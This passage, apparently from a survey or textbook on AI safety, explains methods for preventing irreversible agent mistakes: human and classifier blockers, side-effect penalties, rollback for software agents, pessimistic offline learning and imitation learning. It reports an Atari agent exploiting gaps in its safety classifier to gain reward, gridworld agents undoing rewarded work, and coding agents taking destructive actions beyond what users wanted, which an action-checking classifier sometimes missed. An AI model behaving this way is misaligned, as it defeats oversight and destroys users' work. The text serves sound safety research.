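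When the researchers let agents make mistakes and punished them severely, instead of blocking the mistakes, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalty for entering, and its probability of entering later varied between one in a billion and 30%. Attempts to enter stopped when the researchers switched off learning and randomness. A Blocker is therefore useful even after an agent seems to have learned to avoid a catastrophe.

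The failure in Road Runner came from the agent's search for reward. By dying at the right moment, it could replay part of the first level and score more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the coyote that chases it. The Blocker had probably seen nothing similar in training. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training labels, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An agent that tries many actions and repeats those that earn reward will tend to find a classifier's gaps, even if, like this one, it has no intention of deceiving the classifier.

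The other obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

time per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed for training

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But once the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The Blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

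They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Many real catastrophes can't be prevented that late. By the time a surgical robot is about to tear an artery, the robot may have made its mistake ten minutes earlier, in how it approached the tumour, and no substitute action will help.

Later work has automated more of the overseer's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent trains alongside a robot's policy, learning when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over if needed.

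### Penalties for lost options

All of these methods need examples of irreversible actions or of people blocking them. A different approach scores an action by how many possibilities it closes off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's present state x with a baseline state b, for instance the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

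d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σ over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, and R(x; s) is the highest probability of reaching s from x under any policy. In the version used below, the time taken to reach s does not matter. The agent's reward falls by β × d, where the designer chooses β.

A robot stands in cell 1 of a four-cell corridor, with a box in cell 2. The robot can push the box to the right but cannot pull it back or climb over it. From the start, the robot can reach all six possible states: one with the box in cell 2, two with it in cell 3 and three with it in cell 4, depending on where the robot stands.

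| Position of the box | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 5 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Cell 4 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column shows a simpler penalty that depends only on whether the robot can return to the starting state, so it penalises both pushes equally. In a similar but larger gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with this penalty pushed a box into a corner, although a slightly longer route would have left the box movable. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

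The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one gridworld, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another gridworld, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and by following the consequences of both choices forward in time.

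Even this baseline depends on inaction being harmless. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so a penalty measured against that outcome would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car.

The main objection is that many useful actions are irreversible. An agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs to make an omelette, for example. Krakovna and colleagues agree, so they use a penalty instead of a prohibition. Suppose the robot in the corridor gets a reward of 8 for reaching cell 2, which requires one push, and β is 30. Measured step by step, the penalty is 30 × 1/6 = 5 for the first push and 30 × 1/3 = 10 for the second. The robot makes the first push, for a net gain of 3, and has no reason to make the second.

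This answer works only if the penalty is roughly proportional to the harm, and counting states does not ensure that. Suppose an operating room is described by two things: a vase, which can stand in any of ten positions or be broken, and a nerve, which is either intact or cut. Breaking the vase rules out 10/11 of all states, while cutting the nerve rules out only 1/2. The penalty for the vase is almost twice as large because the description includes more detail about it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which people's feedback could supply. The agent would then have to learn what people value, so the penalty would no longer be a substitute for that knowledge.

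Computation also limits the exact method, which compares every pair of states and uses a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues say the method is not practical beyond gridworlds.

### Undoing the actions of software agents

Agents built on language models now edit files, run commands and call online services. Their advantage over surgical robots is that software can often be copied and restored. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which the program can restore only in part. The paper classifies actions by their effect on the world. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others make changes that can be undone exactly, and still others make changes for which any remedy is impractical or does not exist.

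The simplest protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a stuck agent can request a rollback and give its reason, but a separate reviewer decides whether to allow the rollback. Where no saved copy exists, a program may need to counteract the original action with another one. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, which prepares these compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if a task fails.

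Rollback cannot retrieve an email that someone has already read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments and deletions. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services offer an "undo" for each operation and state its limits. For example, a service might allow cancellation only within a certain time, or cancel an order without refunding it. If a task relies on several services, the whole task can be undone only until the earliest of their deadlines.

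Another solution is to delay the irreversible part. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) lets an agent make reversible changes in a separate copy of the data, while messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. The system checks the whole task before it releases anything from the outbox. This works when the agent can continue without a reply. If the agent must pay for a service before it can use the result, the payment has to go out before the whole task can be checked.

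When an action cannot wait or be undone, someone or something has to approve it first. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an agent that uses a web browser and asks the user for confirmation before critical actions. This method is weak because people stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

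An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful owner might block more than they did. Still, the result reverses the Atari experiments, where a person's decisions were the standard that the classifier was trained to match. How often the agent asks for approval may also matter. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands.

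Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's proposed actions against a list of rules, which includes irreversible losses such as mass deletion of stored data. Actions that only read data skip this check, as do edits to files in the project folder, since users can review those with version control. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that these explanations cannot influence its decision. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to proceed, and a person has to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

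In tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. It missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Recognising an irreversible action was thus easier than judging whether the user wanted it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

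Developers also train the models themselves to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a model must complete a task without overwriting a user's changes. The largest model, Sol, scored 0.83 for leaving the user's work intact, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Because an agent can protect data by doing little of the task, the test also measures how often a model both leaves the work intact and completes the task correctly. Both models scored only 0.44 on that measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a later model, was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as deleting data or making unauthorized transactions, in realistic browsing and office tasks.

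## Learning from records of what others did

In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent cannot safely test which action leads to Hell, but it can learn this from one record of somebody else's choice. If another robot took action 1 in the same environment and earned nothing from then on, that robot is still trapped, but the agent and any others that see the record can avoid Hell by taking action 2.

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn a policy from a fixed set of records, without any further trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) recommends it for settings such as clinical trials and online education, where people are part of the environment and nobody can simulate them accurately. A typical record lists a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the next state. The agent can learn a better policy than anyone in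 the records had, for example by combining one surgeon's way of opening with another's way of closing.

### What the records cover

A researcher can test a program that labels photographs by running it on photographs with known labels and counting the errors. Testing a policy on old records is harder because the records contain only the results of what people did, and the policy would often have acted differently.

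An agent cannot evaluate an action that is missing from the records. One version of the Heaven or Hell problem has a third, harmless action that keeps the agent where it is. A million records of this third action would look the same whether action 1 led to Heaven or to Hell, so no statistical method could distinguish the two environments. A neural network would still estimate a value for action 1, but only by extrapolating from actions that may have nothing in common with it.

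Coverage describes how well the records represent what a policy would do. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π would spend taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the records that show this action in this state. The coverage coefficient is

C^π = max over s, a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A coefficient of 1 means the records look as if π had produced them. If a robot following π would spend 20% of its time on a step that makes up 2% of the records, the coefficient is at least 10. If the step is missing from the records, the coefficient is infinite.

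This definition counts single steps, so the data can meet it much more easily than if it counted whole operations. If surgeons chose at random between two options at each of an operation's 20 steps, only about one record in a million would follow any particular sequence from start to finish. Jiang and Xie call this problem the "curse of horizon". An agent can avoid it by combining steps from different operations, provided that the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next.

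### Choosing by the lower bound

An agent has records of two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Action A has an average reward of 0.70 over 1,000 records, and action B has an average of 0.90 over four. The obvious choice is B, but four records are weak evidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for error that depends on the number of records n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than

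average − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Action | Records | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

A cautious agent takes action A because A has the higher lower bound. It would switch to B if B still averaged 0.90 over 27 records. Researchers call this rule pessimism. Algorithms that learn by trial usually do the opposite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they add a bonus to uncertain actions so that the agent will try them. An offline agent cannot try anything, so it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead.

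Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show how badly an agent can do if it picks the action with the highest average recorded reward. In their example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If ten of the worse actions have one record each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of those records shows a reward of 1. The agent then prefers an action whose true mean is only 0.25. More records don't necessarily help. The paper proves that for any number of records from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best action makes up about 91% of the data and the agent still gets almost 0.3 less on average than the best action would give.

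The guarantee for the cautious agent takes two steps to prove. Let R(a) be the true mean reward of action a and L(a) its lower bound. Let a* be the best action and â the one the agent chooses. If all the bounds hold, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*)

The first step holds because L(â) is no higher than R(â), and the second because the agent chose the action with the highest lower bound. The loss therefore depends only on how well the records cover the best action. All the bounds must hold at once, so the margins must grow with the number of actions. With 1,000 actions, they would be about 1.8 times as wide as those in the table.

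If the true means of A and B are 0.70 and 0.90, the cautious agent loses an average of 0.20 every time it acts, and it will never discover this because it never tries B.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to tasks with several steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h, it estimates the value of an action as

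estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ_h(s, a)

where Γ_h(s, a) is a penalty at least as large as the likely error in the first two terms. Because each estimate includes the value of the next state, a penalty late in the task also lowers the value of the actions that lead there. For example, surgeons may have recorded a certain first cut 1,000 times, but with only four records of what to do after it. The cut itself is well documented, yet the agent has a reason to avoid it. This is useful when mistakes are final, because the penalty takes effect before the agent enters the unfamiliar region.

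With high probability, the total loss compared with the best policy is at most

2 × Σ over steps h of E[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

where the expectation follows the states and actions of the best policy. As with a single decision, gaps in the records elsewhere do not affect the bound.

Pessimism protects an agent from errors caused by limited data, but it doesn't necessarily protect patients from harm. Action A's average of 0.70 could come from 700 perfect operations and 300 deaths. The agent would estimate the death rate quite precisely and still choose A. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) puts the lower bound on a measure of risk instead of on the average. A designer could use this method to compare policies by, say, the average result among the worst tenth of outcomes. Very rare disasters would remain a problem because they may be absent from the records, just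 as they may not occur in simulated tests.

### How much data is enough

Early guarantees for offline learning required records that covered every policy the agent might consider. With pessimism, the records need to cover only one good policy. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the number of records needed under this weaker condition is settled for model-based methods, which first estimate how the environment works and then plan. Newer results still depend on coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), for example, achieves faster learning by keeping the agent close to a reference policy, but assumes that the records cover what the target policy does.

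Coverage may not be enough when there are too many states to treat each one separately. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem in which the agent has good coverage and only four candidate value functions, one of which is correct. The agent's first action leads to one of two large groups of intermediate states, and the group determines where the agent ends up. Each record shows only one step, either from the first action to an intermediate state or from an intermediate state to where it leads. The agent can connect two steps only if the same intermediate state appears in both records. With a million such states, it needs on the order of a thousand records, unless the immediate rewards of the first two actions differ enough to reveal the answer.

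The result is surprising because the agent cannot tell which policy is safe to deploy even though it has already narrowed the values down to a few candidates. Liu and colleagues identify extra conditions that make the problem manageable, such as a clear margin between the best action and the next best.

### Missing disasters and hidden causes

Jin and colleagues assume nothing about coverage, but they do assume that the recorded rewards and next states follow the same probabilities as the environment where the agent will act. Two common faults in real records break this assumption, and pessimism does not correct either of them.

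Survivorship bias arises when failed attempts leave no record. Suppose 1,000 delivery drones fly through a gorge and 1,000 fly around it. Each drone uploads its log when it lands. In the gorge, 200 drones crash and earn nothing, and the other 800 earn 0.90 each. The drones that go around all arrive and earn 0.80 each.

| Route | Departures | Logs | Average in the logs | Lower bound | True average |
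|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gorge | 1,000 | 800 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Around the gorge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The cautious agent sends its drone through the gorge, where it has a 20% chance of crashing. More flights make the problem worse because they raise the lower bound towards 0.90. The margin accounts for chance error in the existing records but doesn't correct for missing ones.

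In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study a milder form of this problem, in which a record may break off partway. They prove that ordinary value estimates remain sound if the recorded information fully explains why data are missing. The estimates can be biased if the gaps depend on the unseen outcome. In a set of hospital records on sepsis, for instance, patients who died had shorter records and, on average, worse organ failure. Wang and colleagues correct for the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of records that were likely to go missing.

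Nobody can tell from the data alone which kind of gap they contain, so someone has to know how the records were made. The correction also assumes that the start of every attempt was recorded. For the drones, a list of departures would be enough to reveal the problem, because 800 drones earning 0.90 each works out to 0.72 per departure over 1,000 departures.

Gaps can also make an action look worse than it is. If a study ends while a patient is still alive, the record shows only that the patient survived at least that long. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) points out that ordinary methods then underestimate survival, even if the records end at random times.

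The second fault is confounding, in which a hidden cause affects both the choice of action and its result. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have fragile blood vessels. Surgeons can feel the fragility but don't record it, and they use a clamp on 90% of the fragile patients and 10% of the others.

| Patients | Success with clamp | Success without clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile vessels | 60% of 450 | 40% of 50 |
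| Sound vessels | 96% of 50 | 90% of 450 |
| All, as recorded | 64% of 500 | 85% of 500 |

The clamp helps both groups, but an agent that sees only the bottom row will conclude that it does harm. If surgeons used the clamp on everyone, 78% of operations would succeed, compared with 65% if they never used it. The records include many operations with and without the clamp, so using a lower confidence bound would not change the agent's conclusion. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports the same limitation in conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm.

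The best remedy is to record the hidden cause. Another is to have surgeons choose at random, so that fragile patients are equally common in both groups, but this means running new trials on people. If neither is possible, an analyst can assume a limit on how strong the hidden cause is and calculate a range of possible values instead of a single one.

### Learning fear by watching

Animals also need to learn about dangers they cannot safely test, and some do so by watching others. For *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to snakes, then edited the tapes so that the same behaviour appeared to be a response to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. The 22 observer monkeys had grown up in a laboratory and had never encountered snakes or flowers. Each watched one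 version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks.

The researchers measured fear by putting food behind an open box containing a toy snake, flowers or a wooden block, and timing how long a monkey took to reach over it. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Before the tapes, both groups reached quickly over everything. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake version hesitated significantly longer over the toy snake than over the blocks and showed more distress. The monkeys that had watched the flower version still reached over the flowers without hesitation.

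A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Every monkey watched tapes of other monkeys that appeared terrified of one toy and calm around the other. Those that saw terror at the crocodile came to fear it but not the rabbit, while those that saw terror at the rabbit came to fear neither toy. Both groups saw the crocodile and the same frightened behaviour, so it is unlikely that frightening tapes simply make monkeys nervous of reptiles. The monkeys were also able to learn about flowers, since in an earlier experiment they learned about flowers and snakes at fairly similar rates when these signalled a reward.

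The monkeys seem to have combined what they saw with a built-in expectation about what is likely to be dangerous. This lets them learn fast, and in the second experiment their fear had reached its full level by the first test, after four sessions. But they may ignore good evidence of a danger that their expectation does not cover. Cook and Mineka observe that people, too, seldom develop phobias of electrical outlets or guns. A designer who builds expectations about danger into a robot likewise speeds up its learning about those dangers but risks making it ignore evidence of others.

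Cook and Mineka attribute the expectation to evolution, which is plausible because the observers had no experience that could explain it. But they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that snakes or crocodiles preyed on the monkeys' ancestors, and their results do not show which features of a toy snake the monkeys recognise.

No monkey on the tapes came to any harm. The observers learned from another animal's alarm, so animals can learn about a lethal danger from survivors who fear it. One of the two filmed monkeys had learned to fear snakes by watching another, so the warning can pass along a chain of animals that have never been bitten. Watching a calm animal can also weaken or prevent this learning. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which monkeys that had first watched a companion behave calmly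 around snakes acquired less fear, or none, when they later saw a frightened monkey. If the calm companion had merely been lucky, its example would have left the others worse off, and a group can pass on a harmful habit in this way.

### Investigating accidents

Accident investigation is an organised way to learn from other people's failures. In aviation, it addresses both faults in the records. Flight recorders can survive a crash, so even a fatal flight can leave a record. International rules make prevention, rather than blame, the sole purpose of an investigation, which gives witnesses less reason to hide what they know. In the United States, NASA also collects confidential reports of near misses, which provide warnings without a crash.

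Investigators can also test a suspected cause directly. In 1954, two Comet airliners without flight recorders broke up over the Mediterranean. British investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, then put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights until metal fatigue tore it open. The test endangered nobody, but an agent limited to existing records could not have run it.

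Studying only accidents also creates a bias, the reverse of survivorship bias. If investigators find that crews were tired in 30% of crashes, they cannot tell whether tiredness matters until they know how often crews are tired on flights that land safely. If that figure is also 30%, the comparison gives no reason to blame tiredness.

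## Copying a demonstrator

Offline reinforcement learning needs records that include rewards. If the records show only what a skilled person saw and did, an agent can still learn by copying that person. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, much as a program learns to label photographs. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and training minimises

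−(average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a)

Training a policy to copy a demonstrator penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to something the demonstrator did. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that demonstrations capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

Copying seems well suited to tasks where mistakes are final because the agent has no reason to explore. A perfect copy of a safe surgeon would be as safe as the surgeon, but an almost perfect copy can be unsafe.

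### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy has a chance ε of choosing the wrong action in each state that the demonstrator visits. A program that labels T photographs with this error rate makes about Tε mistakes, because one wrong label does not affect the next photograph. But a robot's mistake changes its next state, so the robot may reach a state that no demonstration covers and keep making mistakes there.

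Let each step cost between 0 and 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and the policy may then pay the full cost at all T − t + 1 remaining steps. The expected extra cost compared with the demonstrator is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the penalty can grow with the square of the task's length. Their bound is usually stated as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, T²ε is 10, while a bound of Tε would be 0.1.

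Both figures are worst cases. A cloned driver that drifts a few centimetres and steers back may add almost no extra cost. A robot whose first mistake is fatal completes all 100 steps in about 90% of runs, and its average extra cost is 4.9. But quadratic growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence prediction problem in which the same error rate leads to about 4.7 mistakes per 100 steps.

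### Labelling the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

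With DAgger, a learner that drifts towards the kerb gets examples of how to steer away from it, which a good driver's own runs might never contain. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

Its extra cost compared with the demonstrator is at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate that the best available policy achieves on the states the learners reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, so it measures how recoverable an error is. With the same numbers as before:

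| Effect of one wrong action | u | uTε |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator repairs it at once | 1 | 0.1 |
| It costs ten steps | 10 | 1 |
| It ruins the whole run | 100 | 10 |

In the last row, DAgger's bound is no better than the bound for cloning. The demonstrator can tell the learner what to do next, but this doesn't help after a mistake that cannot be undone, such as severing a nerve.

DAgger has two further drawbacks when mistakes cannot be undone. The learner has to reach a bad state before the demonstrator can label it with the right action. Each round also begins with fresh runs, so the method assumes that the environment can be reset.

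### When cloning escapes the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) measured error over whole runs instead of single steps and showed that behavior cloning need not do worse on longer tasks. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this result.

The simplest case has a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, and a learner that considers N such policies, one of them the demonstrator's. Training with the logarithmic loss above rules out any candidate that contradicts a demonstration. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator in a share p of runs would agree with all n demonstrations with a probability of at most (1 − p)^n. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every surviving candidate has

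p ≤ ln(N/δ) / n

For a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and a δ of 0.05, p is at most 1.7%. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error per step falls enough to offset the extra steps.

The result is useful for irreversible tasks because it holds regardless of what happens after the learner first departs from the demonstrator's behavior. Even if every departure were fatal, copying would add at most 1.7 percentage points to the demonstrator's risk of catastrophe. But the argument assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly, that the demonstrations are free of noise, and that the learner can match the demonstrator's actions exactly. Later work examines what happens when each assumption fails.

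A robot often cannot represent its demonstrator's policy, because a person sees and feels things that the robot's sensors miss. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that such a learner is bound to make some mistakes and must interact with the environment to find out which are serious. According to Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, a learner that can query the demonstrator in states it reaches itself needs to represent only how much reward the demonstrator would go on to earn after each action, which can be much simpler than the demonstrator's policy. They prove that this is not enough for a learner that has only recorded demonstrations. In simulated control tasks, their interactive algorithm outperformed both cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's neural network was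 much smaller than the demonstrator's.

Noise in the demonstrations is a problem if the learner has to do as well as the demonstrator would without it. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator takes a stray action with probability η at each step, the number of demonstrations needed for cloning grows exponentially with the task's length T, roughly as (1 − η)^(−T). If η is 5%, only one demonstration in 169 gets through 100 steps without a stray action, and only one in about 28,500 gets through 200. If the learner can ask the same noisy demonstrator what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially. As with DAgger, it has to act to reach those states.

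The third condition fails for most robots. A steering angle is a real number, so a learner will never reproduce it exactly, and its small errors can compound. If each step magnified an error by 10%, a deviation of one millimetre would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that naturally settle down after a disturbance, provided the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. In systems that don't settle down by themselves, no method that relies on demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth.

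The proof resembles the Heaven or Hell problem. It uses two systems, each with a demonstrator whose corrections would destabilise the other system. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, so a policy that imitates them closely will make one of the two unstable. In a simulation of such a system, a policy that sent no control signal made larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

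In the same simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better than plain cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's corrections keep the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both committing to several actions at a time and spreading out the demonstrations.

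### Copying for the wrong reason

A cloned policy can predict the demonstrator's actions well without learning what they depend on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a policy can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light doesn't brake. A policy without the dashboard in its input has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives better.

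Information about the past can have the same effect as the brake light. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one policy saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
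| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A designer who compared the two policies only on recorded demonstrations would have chosen the one that crashed almost twice as often. In their own experiments, de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a small number on the Pong screen. With the number visible, the cloned policy predicted unseen demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

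A policy trained to copy people can learn to repeat its last action, because people usually keep doing what they were doing. If a driver keeps the same action from one moment to the next 95% of the time, a policy that repeats its last action will match the driver's action 95% of the time but will never begin to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

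To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every guess about which inputs matter. They then test the guesses, either by querying the demonstrator about states where the policies disagree most or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Querying took far fewer requests than DAgger. Running the policies is trial and error, so someone would have to use the brake-light policy on the road to discover its fault.

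*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. It attributes these failures to feedback, in which a policy's own actions change the inputs it later receives, and proposes measuring that change and correcting for it. It agrees that hidden causes would be a problem even with unlimited data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) considers these failures an unsolved problem, because each known case has needed its own fix or burdensome queries to the demonstrator. One recent fix, *GABRIL* (2025), uses recordings of where people looked to steer the policy's attention towards what mattered to them.

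### Recoveries that experts rarely show

*RaC* (2025) points out that in robotics, skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so collecting more of their demonstrations still leaves failure states poorly covered. *EgoRecovery* (2026) measured how often robots could recover after a task started to go wrong. Robots trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations never recovered, and adding 300 demonstrations of people succeeding made no difference. Adding 50 demonstrations of robots recovering raised the success rate to 52.5%. Also adding 300 demonstrations of people recovering raised it to 71.2%, or 85.0% with a network designed to make better use of them.

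*RaC* collects examples of recovery by having a person take over from a robot, return it to a familiar state and then continue the task. This is practical when the mistake is minor, such as dropping a mug. A surgeon cannot nick patients' arteries to show a robot how to respond, although a hospital could stage some emergencies on a simulator. A true catastrophe allows no recovery, so the useful examples are of near-accidents, and the cloned policy has to learn from these before it faces a near-accident itself.

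### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A cloned policy always acts, even in a state unlike any in its training data. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that lets the demonstrator decide in such states. The imitator learns in a single run with no resets, and it does not assume that situations repeat or that the environment's rules stay the same.

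The imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies and a prior probability for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it then does the following:

1. It ranks the policies by probability and keeps those it takes seriously. A policy qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all policies ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
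2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these policies gives to the action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

Suppose two policies qualify. One assigns probability 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to swerving, and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.3. If either policy assigned zero probability to swerving, the imitator would never swerve on its own. Cohen and colleagues took the idea of being cautious across several models from an earlier agent that maximises reward under pessimistic assumptions.

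In a toy test problem, the imitator stands in for an employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs, it queried the employee an average of 487 times for roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

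As long as the true demonstrator policy is among those the imitator considers plausible, the imitator never chooses an action itself with higher probability than the demonstrator would. Queries to the demonstrator can add to an action's total probability, but if the chance of a query is θ, that total is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge, so anything the demonstrator would never do remains impossible. Over ten steps with a 10% chance of a query at each, any event is at most about 2.6 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

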